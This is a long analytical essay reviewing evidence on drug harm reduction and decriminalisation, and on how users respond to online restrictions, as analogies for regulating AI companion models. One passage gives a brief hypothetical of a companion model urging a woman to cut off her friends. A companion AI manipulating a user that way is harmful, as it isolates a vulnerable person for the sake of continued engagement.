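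Starting and stopping treatment can both be dangerous. During the first four weeks on methadone, the death rate is about twice what it is later, probably because some starting doses are too high or patients also take heroin. Buprenorphine has no such early peak. After treatment ends, people have lost some of their tolerance and may go back to a dose they can no longer survive. Sordo and colleagues put the death rate at 32.1 per 1,000 a year in the first four weeks after leaving methadone, and at 13.5 after that. Patients who lose their place at a clinic may be in more danger for a while than people who never had one.

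These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of treatment somewhat. People often drop out because their lives are in crisis, which is also when they are most likely to die. Santo and colleagues found that deaths from cancer were 28 per cent lower during treatment, although methadone seems unlikely to prevent cancer. But in six of the cohorts in the earlier review, adjusting for differences between patients left the gap in death rates the same or widened it. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, an overview of systematic reviews, rates the certainty of the evidence on medicines for opioid addiction from very low to moderate.

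Most of this research dates from before fentanyl became dominant in the drug supply, and some doctors and patients suspect that the medicines now work less well. Newer results are fairly reassuring. *Risk of opioid overdose during buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder* followed 8,676 people in Rhode Island who started buprenorphine between 2016 and 2022. Their risk of overdose was 61 per cent lower on days when they had an active prescription. But considerable risk remains. In *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors*, a Canadian study of people who started treatment after surviving an overdose, 5.6 per cent of those given methadone and 7.1 per cent of those given buprenorphine with naloxone died within a year.

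### Supervised heroin prescribing

Some people keep injecting street heroin while on methadone. Swiss clinics have offered them pharmaceutical heroin since the mid-1990s, and Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada and Luxembourg later adopted the practice. Patients inject at the clinic with a clean needle. They get the drug they want at a known strength, and staff can act if they stop breathing.

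The British RIOTT trial compared supervised injections of heroin or methadone with oral methadone. Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues (2006) explain in *Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)* that the oral treatment was "optimised", which made this a harder test for heroin than a comparison with ordinary care. Strang and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in 2010. After about six months, 66 per cent of the heroin group had mostly stopped using street heroin, judging by urine tests, compared with 30 per cent of the injected methadone group and 19 per cent of the oral methadone group. According to *‘This is hardcore’*, a study of a heroin clinic in Middlesbrough, patients in the trial were also more likely to stay in treatment.

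This is strong evidence about a narrow group. Britain recognises injectable treatment only as a second-line treatment for the few people whom standard treatment has repeatedly failed. The trials were also too small to show whether prescribed heroin saves lives.

### Needle and syringe programmes

Sterile needles stop HIV and hepatitis C from spreading through shared needles, but they don't change the drug, the dose or the person's wish to inject. A needle programme therefore requires less of the user than any treatment does, and it cannot directly prevent overdose.

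A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017) found that good access to needle programmes was associated with a 76 per cent lower risk of catching hepatitis C in Europe. Across all regions the estimate was only 21 per cent, and too imprecise to rule out no benefit. Methadone-type treatment alone halved the risk, and combining it with needle programmes reduced the risk by 74 per cent. A 2014 review by Aspinall and colleagues estimated that needle programmes reduced the risk of HIV by about a third, or by more than half in the better studies.

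The uneven results may reflect who visits the programmes more than the effect of providing needles. People who inject most frequently have the most reason to visit, and they were already more likely to become infected. A simple comparison of visitors with non-visitors can therefore make a useful programme look harmful.

### Take-home naloxone

Naloxone pushes opioids off their receptors and can restore breathing within minutes. Programmes give naloxone kits to people who use opioids and to their friends and families. People who have overdosed can't treat themselves, so a kit helps only if someone else is there, recognises the overdose and knows what to do.

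Naloxone reverses an overdose, but it is uncertain how many deaths a programme prevents by handing out kits, since many will go unused. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, an overview of reviews, calls the evidence inconclusive. Observational studies suggest that the programmes may reduce overdose deaths and seldom cause serious problems, but the studies are few and compare different things.

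### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they bought elsewhere while trained staff watch. Take-home naloxone depends on somebody else being present to give it, and the site makes sure that somebody is. The staff can also treat wounds and refer visitors to other services.

The best-known study concerns Insite, which opened in Vancouver in 2003. Marshall and colleagues (2011), in The Lancet, compared overdose deaths before and after the opening. Within 500 metres of the site, the death rate fell by 35 per cent, from 254 to 165 per 100,000 person-years. In the rest of the city it fell by 9 per cent. One would expect this difference if the site saved lives, because people do not travel far to inject. But the death rate near the site was exceptionally high before it opened, and exceptionally high rates often fall without any intervention. The study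 also covered only one site, so a local change in policing or in the drug supply could have had the same effect.

Between 75 and 80 per cent of the studies covered by the overview of reviews reported less overdose-related illness or death, but the overview treats the results as inconclusive. Counting favourable studies gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one.

*Safe Supply at Insite, North America's First Supervised Consumption Site*, a case report, describes a client who received a prescribed alternative to street fentanyl but continued to use street drugs and overdose. The staff reversed every overdose. The prescription also kept the client out of withdrawal and in contact with the service.

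### Prescribed safer supply

Since March 2020, doctors and nurse practitioners in British Columbia have been able to prescribe opioids to people at risk of overdose as an alternative to street drugs. Patients could receive up to 14 tablets of hydromorphone a day, and the prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch them take it. Like heroin prescribing, this "safer supply" provides a drug of known strength, but often without supervision.

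Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality*, matched 5,356 people who received these drugs with the same number of similar people who did not. In the week after receiving at least one day's supply, recipients had a 55 per cent lower risk of dying from an overdose. For those who received four or more days' supply, the risk was 89 per cent lower for death from an overdose and 91 per cent lower for death from any cause.

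That last figure is suspiciously good, because methadone only roughly halves the death rate and many users find hydromorphone tablets too weak to replace fentanyl. People who collect their tablets on most days of a week are probably doing better that week than people who don't, in ways that health records don't capture. The researchers adjusted for many recorded differences but could not adjust for these unrecorded ones. Emergency and hospital visits for overdose also did not fall, which is odd if the tablets were replacing street drugs.

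A second team, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, studied the whole province. *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (2024) compared British Columbia with Manitoba and Saskatchewan and found that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning had risen by 63 per cent more than expected. Their follow-up, *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025), used six comparison provinces and data to the end of 2023, and lowered the estimate to 33 per cent, or about 93 admissions a quarter. Neither study found a clear change in deaths.

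The studies do not contradict each other on deaths, although they appear to. Nineteen recipients died of an overdose in the weeks after receiving opioids. If the tablets cut the risk by 55 per cent, about 42 would have died without them, so the programme would have prevented about 23 deaths in 17 months (19 ÷ 0.45 − 19). Over the same period, more than 1,300 people in the province with a diagnosed opioid use disorder died of an overdose. A provincial comparison could not have detected a difference that small. The estimate in the 2025 study ranges from 3 fewer to 5 more deaths per 100,000 people each quarter, compared with a rate of 4.5 before the policy, so it is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

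The rise in admissions is harder to dismiss. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some patients sold their tablets or traded them for fentanyl, and that the tablets reached people with no tolerance, including teenagers. A study of recipients alone would miss that harm. But the two provincial studies used totals, so they could not trace tablets from patients to buyers. The policy also began in the same month as the pandemic restrictions, and street drugs may have become more dangerous in British Columbia than elsewhere.

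Some critics also feared that the tablets would draw people away from methadone. *Opioid Coprescription Through Risk Mitigation Guidance and Opioid Agonist Treatment Receipt* found that, among 4,636 people already in treatment when they first got the tablets, those who received at least four days' supply were 46 per cent more likely to receive their treatment the following week. The same doubt applies here, since a person who turns up for one prescription is likely to turn up for the other.

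### Drug checking

A drug-checking service analyses a sample, tells the owner what is in it, and can warn other people when something new appears. Barra, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*, describe how this worked for a white powder that a checking laboratory in Spain sent to colleagues in Portugal. A standard instrument matched the powder to three known nitazenes, but some smaller signals fit none of them. More detailed tests then identified a nitazene that nobody had found in street drugs before. The whole process took less than two weeks.

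The case shows that a service can find a new danger quickly, but a single detection doesn't show whether people then throw the drug away, take less of it or avoid taking it alone. Checking also depends on a fact about the sample that doesn't vary with the user, such as whether a powder contains a nitazene.

### The HEALing Communities trial

Most studies test a service on the people who use it, but the HEALing Communities Study tested whether expanding several services at once would lower deaths across whole towns and counties. Researchers randomly assigned 67 hard-hit communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio to start immediately or to wait. In the first group, local coalitions used local data to choose from a set of measures: handing out naloxone, expanding treatment with methadone or buprenorphine, and making opioid prescribing safer.

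From July 2021 to June 2022, there were 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 adults in the communities that had started the programme and 51.7 in those still waiting to start. After adjustment, the rate was 9 per cent lower in the communities that had started, but the margin of error ran from 24 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher, so the result does not clearly show that the programme reduced deaths.

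*Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* (Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar difference of 8 per cent in deaths from all drugs, which was also not statistically significant. But deaths involving an opioid together with a stimulant other than cocaine, most likely methamphetamine, were 37 per cent lower. Naloxone could explain this if the publicity persuaded stimulant users to carry it, but the same publicity covered cocaine, and deaths from opioids with cocaine were only 6 per cent lower. The 37 per cent difference may be due to chance, because the study tested several outcomes.

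Freisthler and colleagues also estimate that the programme prevented 525 deaths. They applied the raw death rate in the communities still waiting for the programme to the population of those that had received it, without adjusting for differences between the two groups. The adjusted difference of 8 per cent would imply about 225 deaths prevented, and the true number could be zero.

The trial may have missed a real benefit for several reasons. Because the pandemic delayed the work, the coalitions had started only 38 per cent of the measures they eventually carried out when the year of comparison began. Fentanyl was spreading into other drugs. The waiting communities could get money for similar services elsewhere, and they already had naloxone and methadone, so the trial compared more of these services with less, over a short period. The trial gives no reason to think that methadone stopped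 working, but it does show that a well-funded campaign to expand a treatment can barely change a county's figures even when the treatment halves the death rate among its patients.

Some claims for combined services are much larger. *Moving towards a continuum of safer supply options* cites an estimate that harm-reduction measures in British Columbia prevented 3,000 overdose deaths between April 2016 and December 2017. That estimate relies on a model of what would have happened without those measures, so it deserves less weight than a trial with a real comparison group.

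### Whether safer use invites more use

The main objection to harm reduction is that people will use more if use becomes safer, which economists call moral hazard. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* compares this to drivers with all-wheel drive taking more risks in the snow. If naloxone prevented a fifth of overdose deaths, overdoses would have to increase by a quarter to cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

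Doleac and Mukherjee made the best-known case that something like this happens. American states passed laws widening access to naloxone at different times, and *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022) used the timing as a natural experiment. After the laws, opioid-related emergency-room visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not measurably fall. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported that opioid deaths in the Midwest rose by 14 per cent. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that naloxone had lowered the risk of each use but that people were using more.

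More emergency-room visits are weak evidence of more drug use, however. Naloxone could increase visits even if drug use stayed the same, because a friend can revive someone who would otherwise have died at home, and people who are revived often go to the emergency room. Fentanyl was also spreading in the Midwest in the same years, which could explain the rise there. Naloxone laws are a poor measure of how many people carry a kit, since some programmes were handing out naloxone long before their state changed the rules.

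Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, reports more basic faults: the origin of Doleac and Mukherjee's Google search data cannot be verified, they got the dates of the laws wrong, and their statistical tests are invalid. Wrong dates are especially damaging in a study that depends entirely on timing.

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) studied the same kind of laws and reached a different conclusion. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, they estimated that naloxone laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 10 per cent. The effect seems to come from states that adopted the laws before 2011, so it may not hold for states that adopted them later, when fentanyl was common. In the 2017 version of the paper, they also found no increase in recreational painkiller use, although a survey of painkiller use is weak evidence about people who inject heroin.

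Analisa Packham raised a similar concern about needle exchanges in the Journal of Public Economics in 2022. She found that new exchanges in the United States reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18 per cent, but that opioid deaths and hospital admissions rose. This is plausible, because clean needles remove one reason to fear injecting but don't prevent overdoses. However, many counties open exchanges because injecting is getting worse, as Scott County in Indiana did after an HIV outbreak in 2015, so deaths in those counties might have risen anyway. Fentanyl also spread during those years, which makes it harder to separate the effect of an exchange from that of a more dangerous drug. Her result supports offering naloxone and treatment alongside needles, but it is a weak reason to close an exchange that is preventing HIV.

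The objection that harm reduction increases drug use applies to some services more than others. Methadone and prescribed heroin replace street drugs, and patients in the trials used less of those drugs. Naloxone and clean needles make using the same drugs less risky, so some people could respond by using more, although the evidence that many do is poor. Take-home tablets may increase use by other people, because patients can sell them. Requiring patients to swallow each dose in front of a pharmacist prevents this, but it also requires a daily trip to the pharmacy, which some of the people most at risk will not make.

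## Decriminalisation, legal sale and age limits

Evidence on drug laws comes from comparing places and periods with different laws, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. Governments tend to change these laws during a crisis and often pay for new services at the same time. If deaths then fall, the cause may be the law, the services or the end of the crisis.

Decriminalising a drug removes criminal penalties for people who hold small amounts for their own use, but selling it remains a crime. Legalising its sale lets businesses supply it, which changes the product and who profits from it.

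### Portugal since 2001

Before July 2001, someone caught in Portugal with drugs for personal use faced up to a year in prison. *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (Hughes and Stevens, 2010) reports that courts rarely imprisoned people for this alone but routinely convicted them. The new law made possession of up to ten days' supply of any drug an administrative offence. *Non-medical cannabis use* gives the limit for cannabis as 25 grams. Police refer users to a regional panel of legal, medical and social work professionals, which can suspend the case, impose a fine or recommend treatment, but cannot require treatment. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* (Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panels classed 90 per cent of the people they saw in 2019 as not dependent on drugs.

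Portugal began expanding its drug services in May 1999, two years before its decriminalisation law took effect. The number of people in treatment rose from 23,654 in 1998 to 38,532 in 2008, an increase of 63 per cent. Deaths in which the body tested positive for drugs peaked at 369 in 1999 and fell to 280 in 2001, when the law was in force for only half the year. Decriminalisation can't explain most of that early fall, but better access to treatment might.

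Hughes and Stevens compared later trends with those in Spain and Italy:

| Measure | Portugal | Neighbouring country |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used cannabis in the past year, 2001 and 2007 | 3.3% → 3.6% | Spain: 9.7% → 10.1%; Italy: 6.2% → 14.6% |
| Problem drug users per 1,000 people aged 15 to 64 | 7.6 → 6.8 (2000 to 2005) | Italy: 6.0 → 8.6 (2001 to 2007) |
| AIDS cases among drug users | 506 → 108 (2000 to 2008) | Spain: 5,085 → 639 (1994 to 2007) |

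The fall in problem drug use in Portugal was too small to be statistically significant, although injecting fell more clearly. The drop in AIDS cases was large, but Spain had a similar drop after expanding methadone treatment. Italy had introduced administrative penalties for drug use in 1990 and Spain in 1992, so comparing Portugal with them does not show what would have happened if Portugal had kept criminal penalties. The figures do count against the prediction that decriminalising all drugs would cause a surge in use.

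Campaigners have drawn much stronger conclusions about Portugal's decriminalisation of drugs. *A resounding success or a disastrous failure* (Hughes and Stevens, 2012) takes its title from the verdicts of two reports it examines. The report that called the policy a failure relied partly on a 45 per cent rise in drug-related deaths between 2006 and 2007. But that count included everyone who died with drugs in their body, whatever the cause of death, and laboratories were testing many more bodies. Deaths that doctors attributed to drugs remained well below their 2001 level. Hughes and Stevens consider expanded services a more plausible cause of that decline than the law, though less stigma may have helped people to use them.

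Félix, Portugal and Tavares (2017), in *Going after the Addiction, Not the Addicted*, built a "synthetic" Portugal, a weighted mix of similar European countries, to estimate what would have happened if Portugal had not decriminalised drugs. They estimate that the reform reduced both drug deaths and the number of people who entered treatment. One possible explanation is that fewer people were becoming addicted. If these estimates are right, the reform did not reduce deaths simply by getting more people into treatment.

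Portugal's results later got worse. Press Herald's *Once hailed for decriminalizing drugs, Portugal is now having doubts* (2023) reports that funding for the main drug agency fell from $82.7 million to $17.4 million after the economic crisis. The number of users directed into treatment fell from 1,150 in 2015 to 352 in 2021, and overdose rates in Lisbon almost doubled between 2019 and 2023. A police officer in Porto explained why he no longer referred people to the panels: "Nothing changes if we take them in." The law had changed less, although a 2008 Supreme Court ruling made it a crime again to hold more than ten days' supply for personal use. These problems suggest that the reform depended on its services, but the drug market was also changing. Methadone does not treat cocaine addiction, and Donn's *Overdose deaths increase by 16%* names cocaine as the drug most often responsible for the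 80 overdose deaths it reports for 2023.

Even so, 80 deaths is roughly 12 per million people aged 15 to 64. The EU drugs agency's *Drug-induced deaths* (2026) estimates the EU rate at 25 per million in 2024, although it warns that countries count these deaths differently.

### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon copied Portugal's decriminalisation of drug possession more successfully than its services for drug users. Measure 110, which voters approved in November 2020, decriminalised possession of small amounts of any drug from 1 February 2021. It also assigned hundreds of millions of dollars from cannabis taxes to treatment and other services, but the state distributed little of that money in the first year. Police had little interest in issuing citations, and very few users sought treatment voluntarily.

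Overdose deaths in Oregon rose steeply after the state decriminalised drug possession in 2021. In *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, Spencer (2022) compared Oregon with a synthetic Oregon made from other states' data and attributed 181 additional deaths in 2021 to decriminalisation, an increase of 23 per cent. Joshi, Rivera and colleagues used a similar method and more detailed death records in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose*, and found no evidence of a link between the legal changes and fatal overdoses in Oregon or neighbouring Washington.

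Neither study fully allowed for fentanyl, which had spread across the country from east to west over several years. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) measured its arrival by the share of police drug samples in which laboratories found it. In Oregon that share jumped in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. They then used other states to predict how many people would have died in Oregon without the measure. Without adjusting for fentanyl, they found 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than predicted. With the adjustment, they found 0.51 fewer, but the margin of error ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years. When they added fentanyl to Spencer's analysis, the effect he had estimated shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

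Hall challenged this conclusion in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* by questioning the measure of fentanyl. When police stop arresting people for possession, they send fewer samples of other drugs to laboratories, so fentanyl's share rises even if the supply stays the same. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 samples a year and finds fentanyl in 200. If the other 800 samples fall to 400, fentanyl's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Adjusting for that share could hide deaths that the law caused. When it adjusted for fentanyl using other measures, the working paper still found more deaths after decriminalisation. It estimates about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington from 2021 to 2023.

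The Washington estimate is hard to explain as a simple effect of the law. Washington's Supreme Court struck down the state's possession law in February 2021, but the legislature made possession a misdemeanour in July. The excess is about 25 deaths per 100,000 people in Washington and 28 in Oregon, where decriminalisation lasted throughout the period, based on 2020 census populations. The excess deaths in both states may have had a common cause, such as fentanyl. But Hall also found a sharp fall in drug arrests in both, so Washington may have done little to enforce its new penalties.

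Whether Measure 110 caused deaths or made no difference is still disputed, and none of these studies clearly shows that it saved lives. Brown University (2024) reports that Oregon's legislature voted in March 2024 to restore criminal penalties from that September, making possession a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail. The campaign group Drug Policy Alliance points out in *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon* that deaths fell in the measure's last months, but by then they were falling across the country.

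### British Columbia's pilot

British Columbia began a three-year pilot on 31 January 2023 that let adults hold up to 2.5 grams in total of certain drugs, including heroin, fentanyl, cocaine and methamphetamine. They were not fined or sent before a panel, and police could only offer them information about services. Possession offences in 2023 fell to nearly a fifth of their 2019 level, so the pilot changed policing.

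Nguyen and colleagues, whose safer supply estimates appear in the previous section, also studied the pilot's first eleven months. Hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by another 1.27 per 100,000 people each quarter, or about 71 admissions, but deaths did not clearly change. The margin of error for the rise in admissions only just excluded zero, and the rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out two of the six comparison provinces.

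More admissions could mean that more people overdosed, or that people who had feared the police were now calling an ambulance, which was one purpose of the pilot. Admissions alone can't show whether the pilot failed or partly succeeded. After complaints about people using drugs in public, the province made public use a crime again in 2024 and let the rest of the pilot expire in January 2026.

### What possession penalties achieve

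In 2001, MacCoun and Reuter reviewed drug law reforms in the Netherlands, the United States, Australia and Italy. According to Hughes and Stevens, they found that removing criminal penalties had little or no effect on how many people used drugs or on health harms. The main benefit was less work for police and courts. Some later studies found slight increases in use. Possession penalties therefore seem to deter few people, though the effect of removing them may take time to appear. Keith Humphreys, a former White House drug policy adviser, told The Washington Post that early results can look good until word spreads about an open market with few penalties.

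Penalties give police a way to deal with public drug use. Porto's mayor wanted to restore them only near schools and hospitals, and British Columbia's first reversal had a similar aim.

However, criminal penalties can also harm drug users. *Community supervision during Oregon's partial decriminalization Measure 110* cites evidence that prison, probation and parole make it harder for people to find work and housing and increase their later risk of overdose. Fear of the police also leads people to use drugs in hidden places, according to *Policing and access to harm reduction services among young people*, and someone who overdoses alone has nobody to give them naloxone. Shame can also lead people to hide their drug use, even without any threat of arrest. Rêgo and colleagues argue that Portugal's law still marks drug users as either offenders or patients, even though most of those it deals with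 are not dependent.

Milder penalties can also reach more people. South Australia replaced prosecution for minor cannabis offences with fines in 1987. Users' job prospects improved, but the number of recorded offences rose by 280 per cent.

A penalty for possessing a companion model would cause most of these harms without the main public benefit, because private conversations do not create public hazards such as discarded needles near schools. It could also discourage people from seeking help. A woman whose companion had urged her to cut off her friends would have to admit to a crime to show the messages to a therapist.

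### Legal cannabis

Cannabis use in the Netherlands did not rise immediately after the country stopped punishing users, but it rose later, as "coffee shops" began openly promoting the drug. MacCoun and Reuter concluded that commercial promotion mattered more than the removal of penalties. A review cited in *Against the stream* found that looser cannabis laws in general were associated with slightly more use by young people. In a comparison of 38 countries, the increase appeared only after five years, and mainly among girls.

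The case for legal sale is that shops take customers from dealers, but this doesn't happen automatically. Canada legalised cannabis sales in October 2018, with few shops and high prices. In late 2019, buyers who reported prices to Statistics Canada paid about 10.30 Canadian dollars a gram for legal cannabis and 5.73 for illegal. Legal prices then fell and more shops opened, and by the second half of 2020 the agency estimated that Canadians were spending more on legal cannabis than on illegal. The shift was slower in California, where taxes were high and more than half of cities and counties refused to allow shops, so illegal sellers kept much of the market.

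Legal sale did not make cannabis weaker. *Changes in Cannabis Potency Over the Last 2 Decades* (ElSohly and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average concentration of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, in cannabis seized by American authorities rose from about 4 per cent in 1995 to 12 per cent in 2014. Most of that rise took place under prohibition, as the iron law predicts. But *Variation in cannabis potency and prices in a newly legal market* (Smart, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) reports even stronger products in Washington's licensed shops, where cannabis flower averaged 20.6 per cent THC and extracts for inhaling averaged 68.7 per cent. The extracts' share of sales more than doubled in two years, to 21.2 per cent.

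These figures suggest that drugs can also become stronger under legal sale. Washington taxes cannabis as a percentage of its price, which should not favour strong products. Shops could offer a wider choice, and many customers chose stronger products. A stronger product is not necessarily more harmful, since a user may inhale less of it, but extracts make it easy to take a very large dose.

Legal sellers also depend on heavy users. *Market Size and Demand for Marijuana in Colorado* (Light, Orens and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the 22 per cent of users who took cannabis almost every day consumed 67 per cent of it. A shop that persuaded these customers to cut down would lose much of its income. Quebec reduces this conflict of interest by selling cannabis only through a public company with a mandate not to encourage use, and by limiting THC content. Even a public seller may come to rely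 on the revenue, but it has no shareholders pressing for growth.

Companion apps have a similar conflict of interest, but it is weaker if they charge a flat monthly fee, because a heavy user may then cost the company more in computing than a light one. The company still gains if guilt stops a user from cancelling.

### Minimum ages

The strongest study of an age limit uses the American drinking age of 21. People just under and just over 21 are almost identical except that the older ones can buy alcohol legally, so a sudden change at that birthday is probably due to the law. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) found that the number of days on which people drank rose by 21 per cent at 21, and the death rate by 9 per cent. Many people were therefore already drinking before 21, and the law prevented deaths even though it stopped only about a sixth of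 the drinking days that would otherwise have occurred (1 − 1/1.21 = 0.17).

Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005, while neighbouring towns kept theirs at 18. *Community reductions in youth smoking after raising the minimum tobacco sales age to 21* (Kessel Schneider, Buka and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13 to 7 per cent in Needham between 2006 and 2010, and from 15 to 12 per cent in 16 neighbouring communities. Needham was only one town, and because it chose to raise the age, its residents may already have been turning against smoking.

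An age limit works only if nearly all sellers apply it and teenagers cannot easily get the product elsewhere, for example from older friends. *The Effect of Enforcing Tobacco-Sales Laws on Adolescents' Access to Tobacco and Smoking Behavior* (Rigotti, DiFranza and colleagues, 1997) compared three Massachusetts communities that enforced their laws through regular test purchases with three that did not. By the end of the study, 82 per cent of shops in the enforcing communities refused to sell to minors, compared with 45 per cent in the others. Teenagers in the enforcing communities reported only slightly more difficulty buying tobacco, and they smoked no less.

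### A legal market for companions

Legal cannabis displaced illegal supply when it was cheap and easy enough to buy. A legal companion service would have to compete with home models, which are private and almost free to run. The service can be easier to start using and often has a more capable model. To attract people who want to keep the same companion, it would also have to promise not to change or delete the character without warning. It could make that promise by contract, without making the product manipulative.

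Limits on what sellers gain from heavy use could also carry over to hosted services. For instance, a regulator could bar an app from charging by the message or require it to make cancelling as easy as joining. Such rules would not affect a free model that people run at home.

Age limits depend most on a point of sale. A hosted service can check a user's age at sign-up and again later, but a website that offers model files can check only before the download. An adult who buys beer for a teenager has to go back to the shop for more, whereas someone who copies a companion model onto a teenager's computer has to do it only once.

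## What users did when online services were restricted

Someone who loses access to a website can open another within a minute, so online restrictions are a closer guide than drug laws to what users of AI companions might do. Their effects are also often easier to study, because researchers can follow visits, payments and posts directly instead of inferring behaviour from death rates.

### Age checks on pornography sites

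Since January 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, chose to block all visitors in all but two of those states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws, counting on them being hard to enforce. People in a blocked state could still reach Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

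*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that had passed an age-verification law with searches in a weighted mix of states that had not. The researchers registered their method in advance, which kept them from picking the analysis with the most striking result. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for the main non-complying site had risen by 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 per cent.

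These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another does not show how many people quit. Google also locates people by their internet address, so someone who connects through a VPN disappears from the state's figures, just as someone who has stopped would.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had installed tracking software. The software records a visit whether or not the person uses a VPN. The table shows what happened to the time that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites:

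| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours before the block | Share of the time on complying sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | – |
| Continued on complying sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | 10 | 21% |

Users gave up as much time as they moved to the new site, so the break-even value of k, the number of times more harmful the new source is, is 2. If harm depends on hours, the laws reduced it unless an hour on the new site was more than twice as harmful as an hour on the old one. The rule works better with shares of time, as used here, than with shares of people.

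Brown and colleagues tracked where people went but did not measure harm. Almost all the movement was to XVideos and XNXX, with no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller sites in the data. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) draws on a Washington Post analysis of traffic to 90 large sites to argue that laws like Britain's systematically drive people to unregulated sites. The American figures from Brown and colleagues partly support this, because people did move to sites that ignored the law, but those sites were large and familiar.

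The panel contains only adults, although the laws aim to protect children, and its indirect evidence about teenagers is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without. The software also missed private browsing, and the analysis followed people for only about two months after each block.

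For companion apps, the most discouraging figure is the 50 hours that the laws did not affect. If only the best-known company obeys a rule, the rule does not affect its competitors' users, and its own users can switch to those competitors.

### Closures of dark-web drug markets

Dark-web markets are websites that people reach through software that hides their identity. Most sell drugs, usually for Bitcoin. When one closes, customers can't use a VPN to get back in, so they all have to quit or go elsewhere. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used Bitcoin's public record of payments to study 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Police raids ended nine of the markets, twelve closed when their operators stole customers' money, and three shut voluntarily.

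Five days after a closure, the number of regular users active on another market was 85 per cent of the number the researchers would have expected without the closure. Total trade across all the markets recovered in nine days on average. If the missing 15 per cent had quit for good and harm was evenly spread, the break-even k would be 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85), so a slightly more dangerous market would cancel the benefit. Some of the missing users may have switched to street dealers.

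The 85 per cent figure applies to frequent buyers and sellers. About 38 per cent of all users made only one transaction, and closures mainly deterred less active users. People who moved to another market had traded a median of $263 on the closed one, compared with $74 for those who did not move. The study's better-known tenfold difference also includes what they traded elsewhere. Counting the people who disappeared after a closure would therefore overstate how much trade was lost.

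About two-thirds of the people who moved went to the same market in the first week, usually the one with the most trade, so the effect of a closure on harm depends heavily on how safe that market is. In April 2022, American and German authorities shut Hydra, which had dominated the Russian trade. *Darknet Marketplace Shutdown Upends Russia's Illegal Drug Market* (The Moscow Times, 2022) reports that users and charities described less pure drugs, more scams and a shift of sales to the messaging app Telegram. These are impressions rather than measurements. A less pure drug is not always more dangerous, but a buyer who doesn't know the dose is at greater risk.

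An Australian government study, *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, followed 12 markets through 2019 and found signs that closures deterred some people and that sellers moved, scattered or switched products. But people also learn from repeated closures. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*, written after the market Archetyp fell, describes recovery as a routine that sellers and users now know well. Users of AI companions could learn the same lesson more easily. Someone who has lost a character once has good reason to save its description and favourite conversations before the next change.

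### Banned communities on Reddit

Defenders of the iron law expect a ban to leave behind a core of committed users who push one another to greater extremes. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar prediction on two Reddit communities, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who consider themselves involuntarily celibate. Both moved to their own websites after Reddit stopped most members of the first from posting and banned the second. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

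Both communities shrank when they moved from Reddit to new sites. The number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 in the Trump community and from about 18,100 to 2,300 in the incel community. Daily posts fell by 55 and 73 per cent respectively. The average member of each new site posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, which might seem to suggest that the remaining members had become more committed.

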